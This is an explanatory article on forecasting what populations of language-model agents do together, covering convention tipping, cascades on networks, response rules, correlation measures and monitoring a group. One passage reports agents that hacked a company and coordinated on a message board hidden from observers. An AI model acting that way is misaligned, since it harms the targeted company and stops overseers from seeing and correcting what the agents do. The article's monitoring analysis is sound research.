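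De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opinion it is biased against. The term does not imply a conflict with human values, since one of the pairs of opinions was cats and dogs. They conclude that testing agents individually cannot guarantee how a group will behave. Yet $\beta$ and $h$ describe how one agent responds, and together with the group's starting state they were enough to forecast the group's behaviour. Individual tests fail when they never show the agent a majority against the opinion it favours.

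### Overturning a convention

Once a group has agreed on a word, a few agents who always use another may get it to switch. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that overturns the convention. In laboratory experiments with people, it was about 25%. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' populations, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word was already in use. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models in groups of 24. With two models, groups changed convention when 20% of agents were committed, and with five, they needed 30% or more. With two others, no share tested was enough, and with another two, no convention formed.

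In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) added committed agents to the mean-field equation and calculated the critical mass for many pairs of words. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could replace one name for an emotion with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. The critical mass also varied with population size before levelling off in large populations. So neither the model nor the convention has a fixed critical mass, but an observer can calculate one for each pair of words from the agents' response rules.

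Even a full set of these figures can leave out a way to overturn a convention. Sometimes committed agents can more easily move the group to a third word first, and then to the one they want, although fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct change. The availability of a third word can also raise or lower the critical mass, even if nobody promotes that word. Tests with only two words may therefore give wrong predictions about a group that can use three.

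In some groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, the new opinion survived after the committed agents left. Two groups of identical agents with no memory can therefore hold opposite opinions because of which agents were there earlier. A researcher can learn which opinion a group holds by asking the group, but not by testing its agents individually.

### Copying whoever earns more

So far, each agent's response rule has stayed the same, but in practice people may replace an agent that does badly. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this in three social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices can leave everybody worse off. They asked three models to write strategies that were either selfish or concerned with the group, then had each model turn its own strategies into code. The code is a complete response rule that a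 developer can inspect before anyone uses it.

In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

The researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and a selfish or collective attitude. After playing in random groups, each user compared earnings with one other user and could copy that user's model and attitude. Users were more likely to copy higher earners, but chance played a large part, and a user copied someone with equal earnings half the time. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

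| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. Another, simpler reason in the public goods game is that a player who contributes a point gets half of it back in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. A player therefore gains more by being selfish in the larger group, whoever is playing.

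Testing one of these models alone could badly mislead a developer. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in the public goods game even when all the strategies were selfish. But when users could copy each other in groups of 64, selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini spread to 65% of the population, and welfare fell almost to the minimum. To predict this outcome, an observer who had read every response rule would still need to know how users choose between them, because those choices determine how many agents follow each rule.

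### Forecasts without partner models

None of these studies measured what the agents represented about particular partners. The agents who saw a list of opinions had no partner to predict, since the prompt only asked which opinion they wanted to support. The strategies in the social dilemmas received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities. Their code may contain assumptions about how other players will react, but the researchers did not try to extract them.

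A partner model would be most useful in the naming game, where an agent earns points by correctly predicting its partner's word. If the models' answers about the game reflect what the agents believe, each agent has a false partner model, because it mistakes a series of different partners for one person. The forecasts from recorded response rules work anyway, since an agent's beliefs can affect the group only through the words it says. An observer who knew only that each agent believed it had a single partner could not predict whether the population would settle on Q or M.

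## How much of each agent's situation must be measured to forecast the group?

In the naming game, one recorded response rule was enough for the whole population because any agent could meet any other. On a social network, one agent may follow three accounts and another a hundred, and they may respond differently even if they run the same model. Baumann and Starnini, whose sharing probability $f(m,k)$ was the first example of a response rule, tested whether an observer must record this difference to forecast the group.

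### Four posts on three networks

They placed 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B on three kinds of network. Two of these link agents at random, with an average of two contacts each in one and five in the other. The third grows by adding agents who link to three existing ones, mostly to those that already have many links. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, but the largest hub had 155. A cascade runs as follows:

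1. A randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seed, shares a post.
2. The program prompts every agent that has a sharing contact. The prompt describes a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement, and gives the post and the number of followed accounts that support it, such as 2 out of 10. The agent answers YES or NO.
3. An agent that answers YES has shared the post for good. If it answers NO, the program asks again whenever more of its contacts have shared.
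4. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

The tipping seed, the smallest seed from which a post reaches half the agents, depended on both the post and the network. When agents had five contacts on average, a post supporting gun ownership needed a seed of about 6%, while "Migration must be stopped" needed about 21%.

### Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred

Neither the number nor the fraction of a Mistral agent's contacts who had shared a post was enough on its own to predict whether the agent would share it. Theories of contagion usually assume that people respond to one or the other, as Granovetter's rioters do to the number. When a fifth of an agent's contacts had shared, the agent's probability of sharing was at most 0.01 for any post if it had 10 contacts, but between 0.20 and 0.94 if it had 100. The number of contacts who had to share before the agent was more likely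 than not to do so also varied, from about six for an agent with 20 contacts to about fifteen for an agent with 152.

The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. The table gives the probability that an agent shares the post when one contact has shared it, and the fraction of contacts who must have shared it for an agent with 20 contacts to be more likely than not to share it.

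| Post | 1 of 2 contacts | 1 of 3 contacts | Fraction needed with 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For gun ownership | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| For defunding the police | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| For limiting migration | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| For stopping migration | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The four posts behave very differently on the sparsest network, where hardly any agent has 20 contacts, but an experimenter who tested only agents with 20 contacts would conclude that the posts are much alike. A tiny seed can grow on that network only if each new sharer makes about one other agent share. Baumann and Starnini calculate that a new sharer of the gun post makes 0.79 others share on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. So the gun post jumps to about 73% of the agents from a seed of roughly 1.6%, while the others grow only gradually with the seed.

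### From one agent's answers to the size of a cascade

An agent may decide several times about the same post, so the probability that it has shared by the end is higher than the probability of a YES to any one prompt. If $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared by then, it has had a chance to share at each count from 1 to $m$. The probability that it took one of those chances is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[1 - f(j,k)\bigr].$$

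Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.5 when two have. By the time two have shared, the probability that it has shared too is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

The agents therefore behave as if each had drawn a fixed threshold at the start. In this example, the threshold would be 1 with probability 0.2, 2 with probability 0.4, and higher otherwise. With fixed thresholds, the order in which agents decide doesn't affect how far the post spreads. The order did determine the outcome for the two copiers, but unlike these agents, they could reverse their choices.

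To get from $F$ to the size of a cascade, Baumann and Starnini use a mean-field theory that the mathematicians James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let $\rho_0$ be the seed, $p_k$ the share of agents with $k$ contacts, and $\langle k \rangle$ the average number of contacts. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared. Then

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{\langle k \rangle} \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \binom{k-1}{m} q^m (1-q)^{k-1-m} F(m,k).$$

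The fraction $k\,p_k/\langle k \rangle$ appears because a link is more likely to lead to an agent with many links. The inner sum runs over the number of that agent's other $k-1$ contacts who have shared the post. One starts with $q = 0$, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for $q$, and repeats until $q$ stops changing. A similar sum over all $k$ contacts then gives the final proportion of agents who have shared the post.

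For example, suppose everybody has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. The equation becomes

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)(3q^2 - 2q^3).$$

With a seed of 10%, $q$ stops rising at one sixth and the post reaches 22% of the agents. With a seed of 12%, $q$ rises to 1, so every agent shares the post. The threshold above which every agent shares is a seed of one ninth, or about 11%.

When Baumann and Starnini used the full measured response in this theory, it predicted most of the cascades closely, including their tipping points. They point out that this is to be expected. Their agents have no memory and see only the post, $m$ and $k$, so a table of probabilities for every $m$ and $k$ describes them completely. Two posts, the one about the police and to a lesser extent "Migration must be limited", spread slightly earlier than predicted, which is more surprising. Baumann and Starnini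 don't explain this. Measurement error may be part of the reason, since each measured probability could be a few percentage points off and small errors matter most near a tipping point.

### What goes wrong with an average

The number of combinations of $m$ and $k$ to measure grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. A forecast would need fewer measurements if it used one response for every agent, averaged over all the numbers of contacts that occur in the network, with only the fraction of sharing contacts as input. Baumann and Starnini compared the cascades predicted by this average with those predicted by the full response, for seeds from 0.5% to 30%. On the network with hubs, the predicted reach was wrong by 0.17 to 0.38 of the population on average, depending on the post. The error was zero when every agent had the same number of contacts, and it grew as they rewired the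 links to make the numbers more unequal.

The average fails on the network with hubs because it gives every number of contacts the same weight, however many agents have it. Numbers of ten or more make up 94% of the average, although only 11% of the agents have that many. The average agent therefore responds much like a hub and shares when a small fraction of its contacts have, so the predicted cascade spreads even when almost no one has shared. Counting each agent once instead lowers the error, averaged over all posts and networks, from 0.140 to 0.090. Weighting agents by how often a cascade reaches them lowers it to 0.076.

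A fixed correction would not remove the remaining error, because it can be in either direction. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average puts the probability of sharing at 0.45 for an agent with one sharing contact out of three, when the true probability is 0.82. The forecast then misses a cascade that does happen, and is wrong by up to half the population.

Measuring the response in a single large group works even less well. If we assume that every agent responds to the *fraction* of its contacts who share a post as an agent with 155 contacts would, every post spreads widely on every network, even from the smallest seed. If we assume the same for the *number* of contacts who share it, hardly anything spreads. This method fails even when all agents have the same number of contacts, unless the response was measured at that number.

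An observer who has the full response can forecast cascades on any network whose numbers of contacts the response covers, without querying the model again. How well this works outside the experiment is less certain, because the experiment used one model, one prompt and networks in which an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other, whereas in real social networks they often are.

### Agents with personas and arguments

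Most useful agents will see more than a count. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents that discussed either a political statement or a maths problem with two possible answers. Each agent had its own persona, which for the maths problems was a worked solution to a different problem. Links between agents were friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, every agent read the latest messages from its contacts, sorted by type of link, then took a position and gave a reason for it in a short message.

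El and colleagues summarised all this in a simple rule. The probability that agent $i$ takes the first of the two positions in the next round is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aF_i + bU_i + g_i)}},$$

where $F_i$ is the number of friendly contacts who hold that position minus the number who hold the other, $U_i$ is the same difference for unfriendly contacts, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which they estimated from its persona and the question. The friendly and unfriendly labels are the nearest thing to a partner model here, and the agents get them from the prompt.

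The rule was scored so that always predicting "no change" would get 50%. Given everyone's current opinions, it predicted the next round with 75–86% accuracy for the four small models tested. Given only the opening opinions, it predicted the following eight rounds with 61–77% accuracy. A rule that used only each agent's persona and the question did no better than chance for three of the four models. An observer also has to know how agents treat friendly and unfriendly contacts, because a version that gave them equal and opposite effects was close to chance for some models. The full rule was about as accurate for groups of 64 in which half the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

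The forecasts were better for groups than for individuals in one respect. El and colleagues sorted the groups by whether a majority formed, lasted, dissolved or changed sides, or whether the group stayed split throughout. The rule predicted how common each outcome was to within about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics. Its simulated agents changed their minds back and forth too often, but those errors mostly cancelled out in the totals. Getting the mix of outcomes right doesn't mean the rule can predict what a particular group will do. When the researchers repeated a run with the same personas, links and question, the outcome often differed, so no forecast based only on those facts could be right every time.

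### Does predicting each agent better improve the group forecast?

In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, a single-author preprint, Itkin (2026) tested whether predicting every agent more accurately also makes predictions of the group more accurate. He used 9,455 of El and colleagues' groups, leaving out 145 with faulty records. He fitted rules that differed only in the information they used, and scored each rule in two ways.

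The first score measures how well a rule predicts single steps. Given every agent's true current opinion, the rule assigns a probability $p$ to the opinion each agent actually held next. The score is the log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, so lower is better. The second score measures how well the rule predicts the group. The rule is given only the opening opinions and generates all the later ones itself, and the score is the difference between the predicted and actual share of agents on each side. The table shows how much each addition reduced each score on questions the rules had not been fitted to, with 95% intervals in brackets.

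| Information added | Tested on | Reduction in log loss | Reduction in group error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts' opinions | New questions | 0.152 (0.137 to 0.168) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) |
| Contacts' opinions | New questions and networks | 0.141 (0.122 to 0.164) | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.8) |
| Two past rounds | New questions | 0.012 (0.009 to 0.015) | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.2) |
| Two past rounds | New questions and networks | 0.010 (0.006 to 0.016) | 0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) |

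Contacts' opinions clearly helped to predict individuals. A reduction of 0.152 means that the rule typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 16% higher than a rule using only the group's average opinion. The improvement appeared for every model and type of question, and simply counting each agent's contacts produced almost none of it.

The group forecast improved much less. On new questions it was still wrong by 6 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. When Itkin divided the questions differently between fitting and testing, the improvement could have been due to chance in three of five attempts. On new networks, the improvement was also unclear at first but became clear when he added information about the personas and questions. Past opinions made individual predictions slightly better but had no clear effect on the group forecast.

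The two scores can move in opposite directions. For Llama agents discussing politics on new networks, adding contacts' opinions cut the log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the group error from 21 to 27 percentage points. A rule that ignored all the other agents had the worst log loss of the three, 0.224, but the smallest group error, 9 points. Itkin chose this case because it was striking, so it isn't typical. It is still consistent with the mathematics, because predicting each agent better at every step lowers an upper limit on the group error, and the error itself can rise as long as it stays below that limit.

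### A simulator that runs on its own output

The two scores differ partly because the simulator uses its own predictions, including the wrong ones, as input. In a single-step test, the rule gets the true opinions every round. In a group forecast, if the rule wrongly moves two agents to one side in the first round, their simulated contacts react to those wrong opinions in the second.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a standard limit on how fast this error builds up. Let $e_t$ be the error after $t$ rounds, $\varepsilon$ the largest new error that the rule can add in one round, and $L$ the largest factor by which one round can multiply an existing error. Then

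$$e_{t+1} \le \varepsilon + L e_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1} \quad\text{if } L \ne 1.$$

Suppose the starting opinions are exactly right, but the rule adds an error of at most one percentage point per round. If each round halves earlier errors, the total never exceeds two points. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the total can reach eight points after eight rounds. If each round multiplies them by 1.5, it can reach 49 points in the same time. This differs from the chaotic café, where the forecaster had the right rule but a slightly wrong starting share. $L$ is likely to be high where a small change in opinion sets off a large one, as happens near a tipping point.

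Itkin found partial evidence of this in later experiments with new groups of agents. For a Gemma model, a rule that used past opinions overestimated how many agents would agree with a statement. About 6.5 percentage points of the overestimate came from the rule's use of its own simulated past. That part fell to about one point when Itkin gave the rule the true opinions for the first three rounds and let it continue from there.

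That rule had another problem, which more accurate steps would not have solved. Itkin had fitted it to three rounds but used it for six. Most of the fitting data had no opinion from two rounds earlier, so he used the agent's opening opinion instead. The data therefore couldn't show whether agents stick to their first opinion or are influenced by the one they held two rounds ago. Both versions fit the three rounds equally well, but they can give different forecasts from the fourth round on.

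### New statements and a very simple rule

In an experiment with 20 new political and social statements, using past opinions made the group forecast worse for Gemma and better for a Qwen model. Itkin then fixed the rules and comparisons in advance and collected 192 more groups, of 16 or 64 agents, on another 24 statements. Neither effect was clear in these groups, so the first result doesn't establish that the two models use the past differently. Itkin had also cut one of Qwen's squared errors by 43% in earlier work by stopping the rule from extrapolating a time trend beyond the rounds it was fitted to, but that improvement did not reappear either.

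Past opinions did help with Qwen when the forecast began after three observed rounds, reducing the squared error by about 12%. But a much simpler two-state rule, which ignores who is linked to whom, did far better. It uses the three observed rounds to estimate the probability that an agent will agree in the next round, separately for agents who agree now and agents who disagree now. If agents agreed $n$ times in total over the three rounds, and $n_+$ of those times the agent agreed again in the following round, the estimate for agents who agree now is $(n_+ + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$. The estimate for agents who disagree now is calculated the same way.

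For Qwen, the two-state rule had a typical error of about 6 percentage points of the population (squared error 0.0135), compared with about 19 points (0.144) for the rule that used contacts' opinions, even after Itkin adjusted that rule's general tendency to agree to fit the same three rounds. Assuming that nobody would change their mind after the third round gave a typical error of about 8 points. For Gemma, the rule that used contacts' opinions did slightly better than the two-state rule, but the advantage could have been chance in eight of ten recalculations, which makes it too uncertain to rely on.

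This result shows that a few rounds of watching the group itself can be more useful for forecasting than a detailed response rule measured elsewhere. It doesn't show that contacts are unimportant. Both probabilities in the two-state rule came from the group being forecast, while nearly everything in the other rule came from groups discussing four other statements. The forecast also covered only three more rounds, and the success of assuming no change suggests that most of the Qwen agents had already settled.

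### The same weights in different situations

Baumann and Starnini's 1,000 agents all had identical weights, the numbers a language model learns in training. Two such agents with the same prompt and settings have the same probability of giving each answer. An observer therefore needs only one table of responses for all the agents, and any difference in behaviour must come from the prompts or from chance.

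Agents in the same situation may still give different answers, because each answer is a random draw. When a technical fault interrupted one of Itkin's groups, he restarted it with the same model, opening opinions and random seeds, but it took a different path.

An observer also can't replace many situations with their average just because the agents have identical weights. Kirman and Koch's consumers had the same tastes, but as a group they didn't behave like one large consumer because their incomes differed. Suppose an agent acts with probability 0.1 after a weak signal, 0.8 after a medium one and 0.9 after a strong one. If half the agents get a weak signal and half a strong one, 50% of them act, but an agent with the average signal would act 80% of the time. Itkin found a milder case when DeepSeek models played households in a simulated economy and each received its own distorted version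 of the economic news. Their willingness to work levelled off as the signal got stronger, and a forecast from one average household was wrong by 0.018 whether there were 100 households or 3,200. Their spending was nearly linear in the signal, and the forecast error for spending kept shrinking as the population grew.

It can also be hard to tell when two situations are the same. Itkin took 152 moments from his simulations and replaced every message with a bare "I agree" or "I disagree" with the statement, leaving everyone's opinion unchanged. Gemma then agreed with the statement 10.5 percentage points more often, while Qwen's overall rate didn't change. Gemma's shift was 21 points in moments from groups of Qwen agents and zero on average in moments from its own groups. An observer who recorded only who held which opinion would have treated the two versions as the same situation.

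Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail in stages until the predicted and simulated groups agree. The first stage uses one response for all agents, the second uses one for each persona, and the third uses one that depends on an agent's history. Itkin's results are a good reason to judge each stage by the group forecast. Past opinions improved the individual predictions in 15 of his 16 comparisons on El and colleagues' data, but did not clearly improve the group forecast.

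## When must the agents be analysed jointly?

A forecast can be right about each agent individually and still be wrong about the group. Suppose two agents each call heads or tails once a day based on a coin toss. Their calls always match if they share a coin, but match only half the time if they toss separate ones. Watching either agent alone won't show which they are doing.

### Measuring dependence

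The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$, which comes to 1 bit for one fair coin toss and 2 bits for two separate tosses. Total correlation is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint behaviour:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

Total correlation is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ bits for two agents with separate coins and $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit for two agents who share a coin. Weaker links give values in between, such as 0.53 bits if the calls match on 90% of days and 0.19 bits if they match on 75%. Total correlation doesn't show whether agents tend to match or differ, so two agents who always make opposite calls also have a total correlation of 1 bit.

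Looking at the agents in pairs may not be enough either. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and a third calls heads if their results match and tails if they don't. Each agent's result is heads half the time, and any two results match half the time, just as if all three agents had tossed their own coins. Yet the number of heads is always odd, and the total correlation is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit, which an observer can detect only by looking at all three agents together.

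Forecasting the average behaviour of a group doesn't require knowing how its members' decisions are linked, but forecasting the risk of an extreme outcome can. In the bank with a hundred depositors and thirty coins, suppose each depositor withdraws on 20% of days. The average is 20 withdrawals a day however their decisions are linked. If they decide independently, more than thirty withdraw, and the bank fails, on only about 0.6% of days. If they all act on the same rumour, which spreads on 20% of days, the bank fails on each of those days. An observer who studies each depositor separately and assumes they decide independently can forecast the average correctly but underestimate the risk of failure by a factor of about thirty.

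### Correlated equilibrium

Agents may have good reason to follow a shared signal. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private recommendation and does best by following it, provided that the others follow theirs. The recommendations may be linked in any way, and every player knows how they are linked.

For example, two drivers approach a narrow bridge, and each can drive on or slow down. If only one drives on, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both slow down, they get 6 each, and if both drive on, they crash and get nothing. With no signal, there is an equilibrium in which each driver independently drives on with probability ⅓. They then crash one time in nine and get 4.67 each on average.

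Now suppose a device picks one of three plans with equal probability: both slow down, only the first driver drives on, or only the second does. It tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to drive on knows that the other was told to slow down, so driving on is worth 7 and slowing down 6. A driver told to slow down thinks the other is equally likely to slow down or drive on, so slowing down is worth 4 and driving on 3.5. So both follow the device, never crash, and get 5 each on average. Each driver still drives on a third of the time, but the total correlation has risen from zero to 0.25 bits.

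An observer who reads both drivers' partner models just after they receive their recommendations can predict what both will do. If the observer instead averages each driver's beliefs over many days, each driver appears to give the other a one-in-three chance of driving on, the same as when there is no device. So partner models can be enough here, but only if the observer reads both drivers' models on the same occasion and keeps them paired.

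Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that under fairly standard assumptions, rational players will be in a correlated equilibrium. The assumptions are that the players have a common prior, and that it is common knowledge that each of them maximises expected utility and treats uncertainty about the others like any other uncertainty. On this view, a probability attached to a player's action expresses the other players' uncertainty about it, so the player doesn't have to randomise. The result doesn't determine *which* correlated equilibrium the players will be in. For example, the drivers with the device and the drivers without it both satisfy the assumptions, but only those without it ever crash.

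### What an agent-by-agent forecast misses

The cost of ignoring dependence can be calculated exactly. Let $P(a)$ be the true probability that the agents next take the combination of actions $a$, given the record so far, and let $P_i$ give the true probabilities for agent $i$ alone. A forecaster predicts each agent separately, with probabilities $Q_i$, and multiplies the predictions together. The divergence of a forecast $Q$ from the truth is

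$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero for a perfect forecast. Itkin sets out a standard identity that splits this divergence in two. One can write the ratio inside the logarithm as

$$\frac{P(a)}{\prod_i Q_i(a_i)} = \frac{P(a)}{\prod_i P_i(a_i)} \times \prod_i \frac{P_i(a_i)}{Q_i(a_i)},$$

and taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$D\Big(P\,\Big\|\prod_i Q_i\Big) = \mathrm{TC}(P) + \sum_i D(P_i\,\|\,Q_i).$$

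The sum on the right is the error in the individual predictions. Better probes or better response rules can reduce this error, but not the total correlation. If a forecaster predicts that each of the two agents with a shared coin calls heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 1.06 bits. Correcting both individual predictions to 50% removes 0.06 bits and leaves the 1 bit of total correlation.

The total correlation is zero exactly when the agents choose independently *given the record*. Many simulations of language-model agents come close to this. The replies are independent in this sense if the agents all reply at once, each reply is a separate random draw, and the record contains every prompt in full. But a record that contains only each agent's opinion may omit a shared influence. For example, two agents may both change their minds after reading the same persuasive message, and a forecaster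 who can't see the message will see an unexplained coincidence. Itkin's rules used opinions but not messages, and he notes that his test data do not show how much of the error came from this omission.

The identity conditions on the record, so it doesn't count agents' reactions to each other's earlier moves as total correlation. Suppose 24 agents in a naming game always agree in the end, on one word in half the runs and on another in the rest. Across runs, their final words have a total correlation of $24 - 1 = 23$ bits. Yet at every step, each agent may have chosen independently given its own memory. A simulation that uses only individual response rules and the schedule of meetings would then reproduce all 23 bits, so strong dependence in the outcome does not prove that a forecaster needs a joint model of the agents.

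Over several rounds, the expected divergences of the rounds add up. For any outcome between 0 and 1, such as the share of agents who agree with a statement, Itkin also gives the usual limit of $\sqrt{D/2}$ on the error in the forecast average, where $D$ is the total divergence measured with natural logarithms. For the shared coin, $D$ is 0.69 and the limit is 0.59. The actual error is 0.5, because the forecaster expects the agents to match half the time and they always do. For larger groups, the limit quickly becomes useless. With 32 agents and eight rounds, a divergence of only 0.01 per agent per round adds up to 2.56, which gives a limit of 1.13, but the forecast of a share can't be wrong by more than 1 anyway.

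### Signals, channels and memories

Total correlation remains when something links the agents but is missing from the record. The simplest case is a shared signal, such as a rumour, a news item or a recommendation from the same device. In software, the signal may be something people don't usually think of as information. For example, several copies of a model may all give the same answer if they receive the same prompt and random seed. As with the friends' shared toss, agent-by-agent forecasts work again once the record includes the signal.

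Agents may also communicate through a channel that the observer isn't watching. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a shared message board. The agents were therefore acting on one another's messages.

Shared memory is a third source of dependence. Suppose an operator makes ten copies of an agent that has just finished a long conversation. An observer who doesn't know what was said is uncertain about all ten in the same way, and reading one copy's memory would reveal what they all remember from it. Treating the copies as independent would therefore be a serious mistake, even if they never communicate. Agents can also acquire related memories by interacting, as they do in small naming-game populations.

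### Any process can be split into agents

It might seem that some groups are so closely linked that one can't describe them as separate agents at all. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this never happens. Take any process that produces two streams of symbols, $x$ and $y$. The probability of the next pair, given the past, is

$$P(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid \text{past})\,P(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past}).$$

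The first factor can be the response rule of an agent that moves first, and the second can be the response rule of an agent that sees this move and replies. Together, the two rules reproduce the process exactly.

For the shared coin, the theorem gives one agent that tosses a coin and another that copies its call. Records of their calls fit this description as well as the true one, in which both agents follow the same coin. An experimenter could tell the two apart by forcing the first agent to call tails and seeing whether the second does too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the real agents work as described. Nor does it guarantee that the rules in the description are simple, since each may depend on the entire past. Because the group can always be split in this way, it is more useful to ask how complex the rules must be.

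Feedback between agents can also make records misleading. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' examples, one agent picks 0 or 1 at random and the other repeats it. An observer who compares the first agent's choices with what it hears next will find a perfect match. The first agent therefore appears to predict its partner, even though it has no partner model and simply acts first.

In another example, neither agent has any memory. One repeats whatever it hears, and the other does the same but makes a mistake 1% of the time. A word passes back and forth between them for about a hundred rounds before it changes. The pair remembers the word, but only in the messages, so an observer who searched either agent's internal state between turns would not find it.

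### What it costs to track a group

To forecast agents with hidden internal states, an observer has to keep a running estimate of those states. Ehrlich and colleagues show that the observer can keep a separate estimate for each agent if the observer sees every message and the agents' starting states are unrelated. Each agent's next state depends only on its present state and on messages the observer already knows, so learning about one agent's state reveals nothing further about another's.

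Estimating each agent separately takes far fewer numbers than estimating all of them jointly. Ehrlich and colleagues consider a ring of agents that play a game of telephone, each passing symbols to the next. The observer has to track nine combinations of internal state and latest action for each agent. An estimate for one agent takes eight numbers, because the ninth probability follows from the rest, so separate estimates take 24 numbers for three agents and 40 for five. A single estimate of all the combinations takes 728 numbers for three agents and 59,048 for five.

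An observer who misses some of the messages may need to analyse the agents jointly. Suppose two agents each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The second agent privately tells the first its colour, and the first then announces that the cards match. An observer who hears only the announcement still thinks each card is equally likely to be red or black, but now knows that they are the same colour, and two separate estimates cannot represent this. The total correlation in the observer's beliefs is 1 bit, even though the agents drew their cards separately. An observer who also heard the private message would know both colours and could use separate estimates, so the dependence comes entirely from missing that message.

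Ehrlich and colleagues measured this effect for two agents with five internal states each. When the observer saw both agents' actions, eight dimensions captured 95% of the variation in its best estimates. When either agent's actions were hidden, the observer had less information, but capturing 95% of the variation took about 22 dimensions.

They also trained transformers on such sequences to see whether the networks would find the separate estimates. The near-perfect probe results don't show that the network uses these estimates, so the researchers replaced its estimate of one agent's state with one from a different sequence and left its estimate of the other agent unchanged. If the network uses separate estimates, its new prediction should match that of an ideal observer with the same single belief changed. In the main experiment, the edit moved the network's prediction about 98% of the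 way to the ideal observer's. Blending the old and new estimates gave predictions in between.

The method failed in some cases. For two pairs that included a different type of automaton, the edits moved the prediction 69% to 90% of the way to the target in three of the four cases. In the fourth, they left it further from the target than no edit did. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

The trained networks also became more complicated when part of the interaction was hidden, but the pattern was less clear than in theory. Networks that saw both agents needed an average of 16 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in their activations, while networks that saw only one needed 27 or 28. The networks that saw only one agent needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons, although in one the difference was only two. There was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80%.

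All of these were small four-layer transformers, trained on eight-step sequences from automata the researchers designed. It's an open question whether large language models keep separate estimates of the people or agents they read about. The mathematical result is probably more useful than the experiments to someone monitoring a group. It gives them a reason to record every message, because a complete record lets them study the agents one at a time.

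### Testing groups of language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked directly for dependence between language models in groups. Ten agents each named a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see each other's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

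Agents do badly in this game when they all think alike. If the target is 127 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low. If they all then guess 13, the total is 130, which is too high, and identical agents can alternate between the two forever. They succeed if seven guess 13 and three guess 12, so they have to start guessing differently from each other without talking.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the prompts described only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

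He then tested for synergy, meaning information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. The three agents who always produce an odd number of heads are a pure case, because two of their calls together reveal the third exactly, while either call alone reveals nothing. The opposite of synergy is redundancy, where several agents each provide the same information, as two agents who share a coin do. One of Riedl's tests measures how much synergy there is between two agents' current guesses when one uses them to predict both agents' next guesses. Another asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do. With $V_t$ for the group's error, $X_{k,t}$ for agent $k$'s guess and $I$ for the information that one quantity gives about another, the score is

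$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

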